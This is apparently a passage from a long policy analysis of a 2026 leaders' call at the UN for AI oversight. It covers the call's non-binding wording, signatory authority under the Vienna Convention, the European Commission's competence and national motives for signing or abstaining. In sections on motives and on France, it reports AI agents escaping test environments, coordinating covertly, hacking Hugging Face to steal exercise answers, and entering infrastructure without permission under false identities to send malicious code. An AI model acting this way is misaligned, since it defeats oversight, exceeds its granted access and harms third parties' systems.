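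The signatories come closest to a promise when they write "We must address these risks and strengthen oversight", but they set no deadline or measure of success. This is the only one of the call's four sentences with "must" in which they speak of themselves. Two of the others are about what AI must be like, and the third is about industry, governments and society in general.

EU judges have drawn similar conclusions from wording. *EU recommendations and judicial review*, a commentary on a case that Belgium brought against the European Commission, describes how the EU's General Court took the mainly "non-mandatory terms" of a Commission recommendation as a clear sign that the Commission had not meant it to bind anyone. EU law is only an analogy here, but international lawyers also look for an intention to be bound, and it is hard to find one in the call.

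Some news reports made the commitment sound firmer. The summary of AFP's story in The Jakarta Post says leaders urged "binding safety measures", and Stanciuc describes the three requests as "requirements". "Binding" fairly describes what the signatories want from companies, since they ask for mandatory testing, but readers could easily think the leaders had bound themselves. Albanese signed the call, but Australia's government would still need a new law or an existing power to require tests of every frontier model sold there.

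### Does a foreign minister's signature count for less?

In treaty law, a signatory's authority to act for a state depends partly on their office. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets out the general rules for treaties, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers represent their state "in virtue of their functions" (English text on Likumi.lv, Latvia's official law portal). They can perform every act needed to conclude a treaty without "full powers", a document in which a state authorises someone to act for it. Ambassadors can only adopt the text of a treaty with their host country without this document (copy kept by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency). A minister for digital affairs would normally need full powers.

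All 21 people who signed for a country at launch are heads of state, heads of government or foreign ministers, who can sign a treaty without separate proof of authority. If the call had been a treaty, the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the UAE could have signed it with the same authority as the German chancellor. Türkiye has never joined the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains this rule, but states generally accept the rule as customary law.

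International courts have held countries to what their foreign ministers said or signed. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that Norway was bound by an oral assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in 1919. In 1994 its successor, the International Court of Justice, found that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Bahrain and Qatar were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make one.

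These cases do not make the call binding on Bahrain. Both ministers had made definite commitments to another state about a particular dispute, and the call contains nothing comparable. Under Article 7, someone who signs as foreign minister speaks for the state. The article does not strictly apply, because the call is not a treaty, but it reflects what governments assume about one another anyway, so it is right to count Bahrain, Türkiye and the UAE as signatory countries. A foreign minister's signature does not show that the president or king approved the text, or that any other ministry has agreed to act on it.

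The political weight of a signature depends more on what the signatory can deliver.

| Office | Signatories at launch | Represents a state under Article 7? | Power to act on the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime minister or chancellor | 12 | Yes | Can propose laws on testing and direct the country's position at the UN |
| President who leads the executive | 3 (Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa) | Yes | Much the same |
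| President who shares power with a prime minister | 3 (Finland, Latvia, Moldova) | Yes | Can speak for the country abroad but depends on the government for most domestic policy |
| Foreign minister | 3 (Bahrain, Türkiye, UAE) | Yes | Can instruct diplomats but depends on colleagues for domestic law |
| President of the European Commission | 1 | No, because the EU is not a state | Can have EU laws proposed but has no vote at the UN |

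A foreign minister's signature is nearly as useful as a prime minister's for exploring a new institution at the UN, because the diplomats who would do that work for the foreign ministry. It is less useful for testing. Latvia's president outranks the three foreign ministers in protocol, but he has no more power than they do to make a company test its model.

### Can the Commission sign for the EU?

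The Commission speaks for the EU abroad on many subjects but does not decide alone what the EU's position is. Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union makes it responsible for the EU's external representation, except in foreign and security policy and other cases provided for in the EU treaties. In foreign and security policy, the President of the European Council, António Costa, and the EU's High Representative speak for the EU. The call covers both kinds of subject. The Commission is used to dealing with common standards for AI products, but a body that convenes states over security risks looks more like foreign policy.

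The leading case on non-binding texts is *Council v Commission*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2016. Switzerland had agreed to help fund poorer EU members in exchange for access to the enlarged EU market. After Croatia joined in 2013, two members of the Commission signed, on the Union's behalf, an addition worth 45 million Swiss francs over five years. Both sides agreed that the text was non-binding, but the Council, which consists of ministers from the member states, sued because the Commission had not obtained its prior approval.

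The Commission argued that the Council had already set the policy in December 2012, and that by signing a non-binding text in line with it, the Commission merely represented the Union. The judges disagreed because signing an agreement with another country requires weighing the Union's interests against the other side's, which is part of making policy and so is the Council's job. They found that an earlier mandate is not enough, because nobody can know the final text when negotiations begin. The Court annulled the Commission's decision but kept its effects in place until a new one could replace it, to avoid damaging relations with Switzerland.

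Germany and Finland were among the ten member states that intervened on the Council's side. Ten years later, their leaders signed a non-binding text alongside the Commission's president. The two governments may still hold the same view of the law. They may see the call as a different kind of document, or the Council may have had a chance to approve it.

The Council's lawyers could argue that the judgment does cover the call. The Council of the European Union's Legal Service interpreted the ruling broadly in *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016), a note written two months after it. The Legal Service considered that the ruling applied to texts with many parties as well as two, and to any non-binding instrument whose content involves the Union, even one presented as the work of a single institution. On that view, it makes no difference that von der Leyen signed as head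 of the Commission. The signatories also ask "regional organisations" to coordinate standards, and the EU is the obvious example.

The Court's own wording is narrower. The judges ruled on "a non-binding agreement resulting from negotiations conducted with a third country", and they treated the amount and duration of the Swiss payments as essential parts of EU policy. The Swiss text was one side of a bargain, whereas the call's signatories owe each other nothing. In this respect the call is closer to a speech, which the Commission's president can give without the ministers' permission. Five days before the launch, von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europe should "pace the frontier" and announced plans to bring the leading American AI labs together (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions*).

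The judgment probably does not require the Council's approval for such a general appeal, but the point is arguable. The Commission's case would be weakest on the proposed institution, because whether the EU should support a new UN body is a foreign policy choice. It would also be hard to show that EU leaders had already made that choice, since they held their first in-depth discussion of AI only on 13 November, in Dublin, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

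A court would also have to decide whose act the signature was. In *NF v European Council* (2017), the General Court of the European Union considered a migration deal that a press release had announced as one between the EU and Turkey. It concluded that the national leaders, not an EU institution, had made the deal, and that it therefore had no jurisdiction. The title beside von der Leyen's name is good evidence that she signed for the Commission, but judges would consider other evidence too.

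The EU has a routine way to avoid such disputes. *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (Council of the European Union, 2017) records the Council's arrangement with the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service to receive non-binding texts in time to consider them. It is unclear whether the Commission followed this arrangement during the week of phone calls before the launch.

There is little evidence of how the Council and the member states reacted. The European Council's (2026) summary of the conclusions that EU leaders adopted in mid-October lists competitiveness, Ukraine, migration and several other subjects, but not AI, though the leaders may still have discussed the signature. At the Dublin meeting Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation on AI governance, and Xinhua mentions no complaint about von der Leyen. Many governments had little reason to complain, since twelve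 of the 27 member states had signed the same text by 24 September.

### What the Commission's signature meant for Sweden and Italy

Sweden and Italy were not on the launch list, and von der Leyen's signature did not make them signatory countries, because the Commission represents the Union as a whole rather than each member state. The text would not have bound either country even if it had signed.

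In 2005 Sweden proposed on its own that an international treaty on pollutants should cover PFOS, a group of industrial chemicals, while the EU was following a common strategy. The Commission sued, and in 2010 the Court of Justice found that Sweden had breached its duty to cooperate loyally with the Union. The Commission relied on this ruling in the Swiss dispute because it shows that a common EU position need not take any particular form.

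If Sweden opposed an AI institution at the UN, the Commission would have to show that the EU had a common position in favour of one before it could object. After the Swiss judgment, the Commission president's signature alone could hardly create that position. Sweden also keeps its own vote in the General Assembly, where the EU can speak but not vote.

Italy endorsed the declaration at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 alongside the EU, which shows that governments treat the EU's endorsement as separate from their own. If the EU's endorsement had been enough, Italy would not have needed to give its own. The timeline in the Council of the European Union's *International summits addressing artificial intelligence* likewise attributes the commitments made at that summit to "the EU and 27 countries".

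Von der Leyen's signature could still affect Sweden and Italy through EU law, because the Commission has an almost exclusive right to propose it. The EU's AI Act already requires companies to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models and report serious incidents, and it applies in Sweden and Italy as it does in Finland. If the Commission followed up the call by proposing stricter rules, Sweden and Italy would vote on them in the Council, but a large enough majority could outvote the two countries. The new law would then bind them whether or not they had signed the call.

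### Is a non-binding appeal worth anything?

When NRK asked Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's digitalisation minister, what an appeal changes, he first replied, "Nei, det kan du si" (roughly, "Well, you may ask"), according to Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen. He then defended the appeal by saying that governments had little choice but to try.

Micaelsen's answer was candid, and reasonable for a Norwegian minister, who cannot order an American company to test its models. But although it explains why Norway would try an appeal, he did not explain why it would work. He also said that AI needs stronger regulation, so he was not offering the appeal as a substitute for law.

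The argument that signing requires nothing of a government rests on what governments could have promised instead. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the leaders' appeals that week but said the situation required "practical solutions". He wanted every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and bar companies that could not meet basic safety requirements from its market. He also wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones.

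A government could start on most of this at home without waiting for the UN. Doing so would have drawbacks, though, perhaps lost access to the best models or a quarrel with Washington. Signing the call does not commit a government to any such sacrifice, so a signature does not show whether it would accept one. Most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States and China, which had not signed, so companies outside the signatory countries would bear most of the cost of testing.

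Earlier declarations have a mixed record. At Bletchley Park in 2023, governments including the United States and China committed to cooperating on the risks of AI. Nearly three years later, the signatories of the call were still asking for common standards and shared incident reports. But the Bletchley meeting began a series of AI summits, and Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the same time. Such institutes are one source of the expertise that the signatories now want every region to have.

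Supporters of declarations can point to how quickly others took up the call. Three days after the launch, three groups that work on AI safety and governance, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, published their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) on recursive self-improvement (RSI), which 22 organisations had signed by 28 September. The groups urged more governments to join the "coalition" behind the call, and asked all of them to open negotiations on international thresholds and on an authority able to verify them. They also wanted independent auditors, not companies, to decide the scope of tests and to be free to publish the results. The call lists thresholds and verification as functions of a body that states might explore creating, whereas the three groups made them the starting point for a negotiation.

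The campaigners also described the signatories as more than 27 heads of state and government, although some are foreign ministers.

Mark Brakel (2026), the Future of Life Institute's policy director, wrote in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* that heads of state had recognised for the first time that companies alone could not manage the risks of AI. He called the leaders' proposal for an international institution and the AI companies' proposal for on-site inspectors "excellent first steps", but wanted binding oversight and no liability shield for the companies. "For the first time" overstates how new this recognition was, given what governments had agreed at Bletchley Park. These groups were already campaigning for tighter control, so their use of the call doesn't show that it has changed any government's policy.

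The most encouraging precedent is the Helsinki Final Act, a non-binding agreement on security and cooperation in Europe that 35 states signed in Finland in 1975. It included commitments on human rights, and after the Soviet Union signed it, dissidents in Moscow used it from 1976 to document their government's violations. But the Final Act was a long text in which governments made promises about their own conduct and agreed to meet again to review them. The signatories of the call mostly make requests of others. A campaigner in Madrid or Nairobi who wanted to hold the government to its signature would have little to quote beyond the sentence about addressing risks and strengthening oversight.

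## Why did these governments sign?

The signatories gave their reasons jointly, in the text of the call. The most concrete is that AI systems had recently got past their safeguards and into other people's computers. They name no incident, but one from that summer fits the wording closely. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A UN scientific panel described the episode just as the General Assembly opened, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The signatories want companies to make testing before release mandatory, but this might not have prevented the incident, because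 the agents escaped during the tests.

Every government in New York could have heard this news, so it can't explain why 20 countries signed at launch and most did not. The Center on International Cooperation reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's debate, compared with five statements four years earlier. A leader who had to say something about AI that week could sign a short text that was ready and demanded very little. Governments also had interests of their own. Carney and his ministers have said the most about Canada's. For Germany, Singapore, the UAE, Kenya and South Africa, the explanations below are inferences from policy and circumstances, not reasons those governments gave for signing.

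### Canada and the "technology stability" body

Mark Carney was discussing an international body for AI three months before the call. On 17 June the G7 leaders met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Canadian company Cohere. According to Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, Sam Altman proposed a forum where countries could set standards together, and Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board (Hemmadi, 2026, *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards*). Carney also reportedly said that Washington could take the lead. The account is second-hand, and Lehane had an interest in making his company's proposal sound welcome.

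The comparison would have come easily to Carney, who chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018 and has led the Bank of Canada and the Bank of England. The G20 set up the board in 2009, after the financial crisis. It brings together the authorities responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international financial institutions and committees of central bank experts, according to the board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). The members agree on rules for banks and markets, each puts them into its own law, and they review one another's progress. The board cannot fine a bank or compel a member to adopt the rules.

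Zeff and colleagues report that by September Carney had proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) describes it as a board "to regulate AI", which suggests more power than helping to set norms. If Carney has the Financial Stability Board in mind, the first description is probably more accurate.

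Carney's body and the institution in the call would both set standards. A board modeled on the financial one could probably also handle the institution's other two functions, verification and emergency meetings, because the financial board's members already check on one another and confer in a crisis.

The two ideas differ more in who would belong. The call is addressed to the 193 UN member states. Of the 20 signatory countries at launch, only eight have a seat on the Financial Stability Board: Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain and Türkiye. Norway and Finland, which started the call, have no seat, and neither do Kenya and the UAE. The board consults about 70 other jurisdictions through regional groups, but they have less influence than governments with a vote. But the United States and China both sit on the board, and 24 jurisdictions can agree on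 a technical standard much faster than 193 states. Carney may intend a different membership, but if he copied the financial model closely, several of his fellow signatories would be left out.

Carney has expressed economic worries about AI as well as safety ones. The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reports that in June he drew a parallel between a shutdown at Anthropic and "model risk" in banking, the danger that many firms rely on the same flawed calculation. He said nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong to accept the situation and not diversify, and he wanted AI infrastructure to have more redundancy and variety. Such a policy would also suit Cohere, whose chief executive sat beside him at the G7 meeting.

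Canada's June strategy committed $2.3 billion to AI, with targets of 250,000 jobs and a national supercomputer by 2031, but Stan (2026), in *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety*, found no concrete timelines for safety regulation. Canada has had an AI Safety Institute since late 2024, but an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued. When Carney signed the call for mandatory testing, his government had no general AI law it could use to require it.

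His AI minister, Evan Solomon, sounded less ambitious than the prime minister. On 23 September reporters asked whether Canada was leading the international efforts. Solomon said it was "advocating alongside our partners", then turned to domestic matters, including proposed rules for chatbots. He claimed a "very leading" role only for Canada's investment of $150 million in the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, 2026). Solomon may simply have been cautious. Donald Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and Canada sends most of its exports there.

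Signing also fitted Carney's wider foreign policy. On the day of the launch, Canada, Australia, Barbados, Brazil, the EU, India and Kenya started a coalition called Partners for Multilateralism, which lists AI among the problems it is meant to address. Canada, Australia, Kenya and the Commission's president were also on the launch list. Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney advances collective security, climate, and peace priorities* (2026) explains the coalition by saying that the international order "faces a rupture" and that Canada wants to help build a new one and have more influence in it. The government gave this reason for the coalition, but it applies equally well to the call. This position also marks a change from June, when Carney was reportedly content for Washington to lead.

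The "technology stability" body was still a proposal in mid-November. Carney launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence in October, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ties it to the country's own strategy. On 17 November he met President Xi Jinping of China. The Canadian account says they agreed to strengthen cooperation but gives no mechanism or timetable, as EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) points out. The next day, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Carney urged governments to coordinate their oversight of AI and proposed methods of monitoring and a way to share lessons from incidents. He called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", as Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026) reports.

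Those two proposals are close to the call's requests for verification and shared incident reports. The audience had changed since June, when the discussion was about aligning standards "between the democracies", as Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, put it. By November Carney was making the case in China.

### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health database

On 23 September, two days after the launch, Anthony Albanese disclosed at a press conference in New York that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. The Center on International Cooperation lists the disclosure among the week's developments, alongside the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

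It isn't clear whether this incident is why Australia signed. Albanese may well have known about it when he agreed to the text, and the call's complaint about AI systems gaining unauthorised access would then have described something that had happened to his own government. But he didn't make it public until Wednesday, and that disclosure doesn't prove he had the incident in mind before Monday. The drafters also can't have had the Australian case in mind unless he or someone else had told them about it privately.

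How serious the incident was depends on what the agent could read. Health statistics are often totals and averages that can't be used to identify a patient, though a statistical agency may hold the individual records behind them. Access alone does not establish that anyone's medical history leaked.

The incident does show how Australia could gain from governments sharing reports of serious incidents, as the signatories request. The world learned of this one from a prime minister answering questions in New York. If governments had already been sharing reports, officials in Ottawa or Singapore could have checked their own databases before the story reached the press. Australia would get the same early warning of incidents elsewhere.

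Australia's domestic AI rules are lighter than the call might suggest. In 2024 the government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but in its National AI Plan of December 2025 it set them aside and relied on existing laws. It also announced an AI Safety Institute, to open in early 2026. A mandatory test for every frontier model would therefore return Albanese's government to a stricter policy it had dropped less than a year before.

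Australia has shown that it will regulate American technology companies. Since December 2025 it has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main social media platforms. Frontier AI is harder for it to regulate alone, because the developers could withhold their best models from a market of about 27 million people. Acting with 19 other countries would make that threat less credible, so Albanese may have found the call more attractive than a national law.

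### Germany's companies buy frontier models

At the end of their June summit, the G7 leaders, including Germany's Merz and Canada's Carney, said that the risks of frontier models required information sharing and coordination between financial regulators, banks and technology companies. They directed finance ministers and central bank governors to examine the opportunities and risks in finance, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026). The call covers much more than banks, but Merz and Carney had already accepted that frontier models need coordination across borders.

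Merz is otherwise an unlikely supporter of stricter AI rules. In November 2025 Germany and France asked for a 12-month delay to the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk uses. He has often complained that European regulation holds industry back.

Merz could support the call without adding much to the burdens he wants to reduce. The rules for high-risk uses affect companies that build AI into products such as machines and medical devices, and Germany has many such companies. Tests of frontier models would fall on the developers, most of which are American or Chinese. In 2024 Germany's best-known contender, Aleph Alpha, gave up competing to build the largest models. A German engineering firm that puts an American model into its machines would be glad if someone else had already tested the model.

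Germany has little independent power over frontier models. The government chose the Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy and telecommunications, as its main supervisor under the AI Act, but the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. Signing could hurt German trade, because the United States is the largest customer for German exports and American officials have repeatedly attacked Europe's digital rules. However, signing a non-binding text with 21 other signatories is a fairly safe way to disagree with them.

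### The Commission already had most of this in law

Ursula von der Leyen had the least to change, because the EU's AI Act already contains much of what the call requests. Since August 2025 the Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default includes any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The duties also apply to American developers if they offer their models in the EU. Von der Leyen had also made frontier AI a theme of her annual speech to the European Parliament five days before the call.

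| Request in the call | Closest equivalent in the EU | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent safety protocols | A code of practice under which developers write down how they will assess and limit risks | The code is voluntary |
| Mandatory testing before a model goes into use | Developers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave | Developers do not need a regulator's approval to release a model |
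| Independent evaluation with enough access | The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts, and can demand access to it | The Commission may do this but need not do it for every model |
| Shared reporting of serious incidents | Developers must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities | Governments outside the EU have no right to the reports |
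| A meeting of states when a capability threshold is crossed | None | The Act's threshold measures computing power and triggers duties for the developer alone |

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, seven weeks before the call. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The EU loosened another part of the Act the same summer. Amendments in force since 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, *The National Law Review* reported. The delay does not apply to the duties in the table, and "high-risk" in the Act refers to a system's purpose, such as sorting job applications. It would therefore be only partly fair to criticise von der Leyen for calling for more control in New York while reducing it in Brussels.

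The Commission has an interest in other governments adopting rules like the EU's, though von der Leyen does not give this as a reason for signing in the text. If Canada and Singapore required the same tests, developers would have less reason to release models in Europe later than elsewhere. American officials would also find it harder to portray testing as a European trade barrier. However, the EU could lose some control under the proposed institution, because it would have to negotiate standards that it now writes itself.

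### Singapore sells trust in testing

Singapore has no general AI law and prefers voluntary frameworks, but it has worked on testing for longer than most governments. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, a toolkit companies can use to check their own systems against a set of principles. Its AI Safety Institute, at Nanyang Technological University, has helped lead joint exercises with institutes abroad. In one 2025 exercise, they tested in several languages whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. In January 2026 the government added a framework for companies that use AI agents.

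Singapore can already supply the kind of "trusted evaluation" requested for every region. Few other places in Southeast Asia have the staff for it, and Singapore's dependence on finance, shipping and logistics gives it commercial reasons to be the place where others send their systems for checking. The word "mandatory" fits its policy less well, but Lawrence Wong could accept it in a text that is addressed to companies and does not specify the means.

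Wong also has to keep on good terms with both Washington and Beijing. The United States is the largest foreign investor in Singapore, and China is its largest trading partner. Singapore has tried to make AI safety a subject on which it doesn't have to choose between them. In 2025 it hosted a conference that produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of AI safety research priorities with contributors from American and Chinese institutions. The call suited this approach because it named neither country. If either had started the call, signing would have been much harder for Wong.

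Singapore also has a more general motive. Its diplomats have argued for decades in other fields that small states do better under common rules than in a contest of strength, and in 1992 Singapore founded the Forum of Small States at the UN to make this case. Singapore can't make OpenAI or DeepSeek submit to a test on its own, but an international institution in which it had a voice perhaps could.

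### Emirati data centres and American chips

The UAE has tied more of its economic future to AI than most other signatories have. It appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and the Emirati investment company MGX holds a stake in OpenAI. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Emirati technology group G42 is building the campus, and OpenAI is to use the first part.

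All this depends on chips from the American company Nvidia, which the UAE may import only with Washington's permission. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. American officials had long worried that China could obtain or use such chips, and G42 had to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested in it in 2024.

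The UAE took little risk by signing a text so far from the American position, because nothing in the text limits the size of data centres or the number of chips. Signing may also have helped the UAE, because a government that wants Washington to trust it with sensitive technology has reason to present itself as a careful owner, and supporting testing and verification is one way to do that.

The choice of signatory may have limited the risk further. Abdullah bin Zayed signed as foreign minister. His brother Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser, chairs G42 and MGX and has led much of the country's AI diplomacy, but his name is not on the launch list. The UAE may have sent the text to the foreign ministry only because it came up at the UN. Either way, having the foreign minister sign kept the signature at some distance from the chip negotiations.

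Verification could later become awkward for the UAE, because inspectors checking where companies train the largest models would need to visit Abu Dhabi.

### Did African governments ask for the line on unequal access?

The signatories want stronger oversight of AI, but "without widening the gap between countries" in who can benefit from it. The phrase seems written with the two African leaders on the launch list, William Ruto and Cyril Ramaphosa, in mind, but neither government is known to have asked for it. Støre and Stubb could have included it from the start because they expected African leaders to want it.

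They would have had good reason to expect that. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024 that put development and local capacity first. In April 2025 dozens of African governments endorsed a declaration in Kigali, Rwanda, that proposed a $60 billion AI fund for the continent. South Africa made AI and data governance a theme of its G20 presidency the same year. In the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, equitable access was among the most prominent issues when countries spoke about AI, according to a UN summary quoted by the Center on International Cooperation.

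But Africans were not the only ones to talk this way. The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, one drafted by the United States and one by China, and both dealt with the gap between rich and poor countries. In *UN ambassador Lametti* (The Canadian Press, June 2026), Canada's ambassador to the UN says Canada is pushing for AI adoption that is both safe and equitable. By 2026 a line about unequal access was close to standard in any AI text meant for the UN, so leaving it out would have been more significant than including it.

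The wording also offers African countries less than they had asked for in Kigali. The only specific request is for access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". A health ministry in Nairobi could use that to find out whether a diagnostic system works for Kenyan patients. This access would not pay for chips or electricity, or give Kenyan companies the right to use the best models.

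Kenya has particular reasons to care about how AI companies behave. A contractor paid Kenyan workers less than two dollars an hour to label descriptions of violence and abuse so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT safer. The government wants better jobs, and its AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 aims to make the country a regional centre for AI research and business. In 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced a billion-dollar plan that included a geothermal-powered data centre. Ruto therefore has to attract the companies that the call would subject to tests. Signing carried little risk for him because the call asked for both oversight and access.

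South Africa had another reason to prefer a UN institution. In July 2025 South Africa and the other BRICS countries issued a statement that put the UN at the centre of AI governance. A few months later Trump announced that the United States would not invite South Africa to the 2026 G20 summit, which it was hosting. A government excluded from a smaller forum will value the UN more, because it has a seat there by right. South Africa's interests probably differ here from those of Canada, which has a place in nearly every small forum.

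South Africa's AI rules were at an early stage. The government had published a framework for a national policy in 2024 but had no testing body comparable to Singapore's. If other governments shared their evaluations, South African regulators could use the results long before they could produce their own.

### Half of the safety institute network signed at launch

Several signatories already belonged to a group that does some of what the call requests. In November 2024 ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The European Commission's AI Office represents the EU. Kenya joined although it had not yet set up an institute.

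Of the network's ten founding members, Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission were on the launch list, and France became the sixth to sign two days later. The other four, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, did not sign at launch. Germany is linked to the network through the EU, while South Africa and the UAE were not among its founders.

The overlap is weak evidence that experience with testing made it easier to sign. Officials in these countries already knew what an evaluation involves and how little a government can learn without a developer's help, but Britain and the United States, which have the strongest testing institutes, did not sign.

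The network's limits also help to explain why the call asks for shared evaluation. Its members compare methods and run joint tests, but they cannot require a company to hand over a model. Kenya was the only African country among the founders, and no founder came from Latin America or the Middle East. To get a trusted opinion on a new model, a government in one of those regions would have to ask a member or rely on the company that made it.

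## Which governments did not sign, and does it matter?

The day after the launch, Stanciuc named six of the biggest AI powers that had not signed: the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India. Most of the companies that build the most capable models are headquartered in the United States and China. France signed on 23 September and is the only one of the six known to have done so.

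The United States, China and the United Kingdom were still not on the Norwegian government's list of 25 September. Japan and India were not on the list Gigazine published a day earlier. At least two unidentified countries joined between those lists, so one of them could have been Japan or India. That is unlikely, because either would have been the largest Asian economy to sign and somebody would probably have reported it. About 30 countries had signed by early November, but no full list of names accompanied that figure.

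It isn't clear which of the six governments Støre and Stubb asked to sign, and neither man is known to have said who turned them down. A government may be missing from the list because it refused, replied too late or was never asked.

A leader's absence from the launch list is weak evidence that their government opposes regulating AI. Brazil's President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was not on the list, but he told the General Assembly that failing to address the regulation of big technology companies and AI would be "an unforgivable historical omission", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

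### France called the Security Council together before it signed

As president of the UN Security Council in September, France convened a meeting of ministers on AI on the 23rd, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. The Center on International Cooperation notes that it was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems.

Barrot later gave his reasons in an essay for the journal Le Grand Continent, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). He pointed to two groups of accidents that summer. In the first, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, trying to steal the answers to the exercise they were working on. In the second, several versions of Anthropic's Claude, which were not supposed to have internet access, entered another company's infrastructure without permission and tried to send out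 malicious code under false identities. Barrot thought it naive to assume that governments knew about every such incident.

The Council deals with international peace and security, so France also had to explain why AI belonged there. It argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

At the meeting, Barrot said that AI capabilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged countries to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to a Chinese-language report by 尚 and 谭 (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. He could have signed the call two days earlier without contradicting these views.

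The French government is not known to have explained the delay. Reluctance to sign other countries' texts seems an unlikely reason. At the end of 2025 France supported a statement on AI and international security that Slovenia initiated, along with Denmark and Greece, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. Barrot may have preferred to stay neutral until he had the Americans, Chinese and Russians in the room.

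France signed on 23 September, though its ambitions in AI may have made the decision harder, because mandatory testing would apply to French developers too. The day before, President Emmanuel Macron had told the General Assembly that France intended to take part in the race to develop frontier models. In the same speech he said countries needed the capacity to audit such models and should not depend on "a handful of private actors".

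France, Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia were the only signatories among the Security Council's 15 members. France has a permanent seat, and the other three held elected ones. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, so the signatories had no realistic prospect of getting their institution through the Council if the United States or China opposed it.

### The United States opposes the institution itself

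President Donald Trump came closest to refusing in public. In his General Assembly speech on 22 September, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and promised to encourage the technology, though he added that his government would watch it closely. He did not name the call in the remarks Xinhua reported, but he clearly meant things like a new international institution.

His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, put the position to the Security Council the next day. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he said worries about control were no reason to pause development or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". The call's signatories do not ask for a pause, but his objection to new global governance applies directly to their proposal. Kratsios also warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which would be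 an objection even to a modest body if it might grow.

Kratsios had already told the Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", in a speech quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he repeated the point at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Before they telephoned, Støre and Stubb must have known that the United States would probably refuse. To get an American signature, they would have had to drop the institution, which was the call's largest idea.

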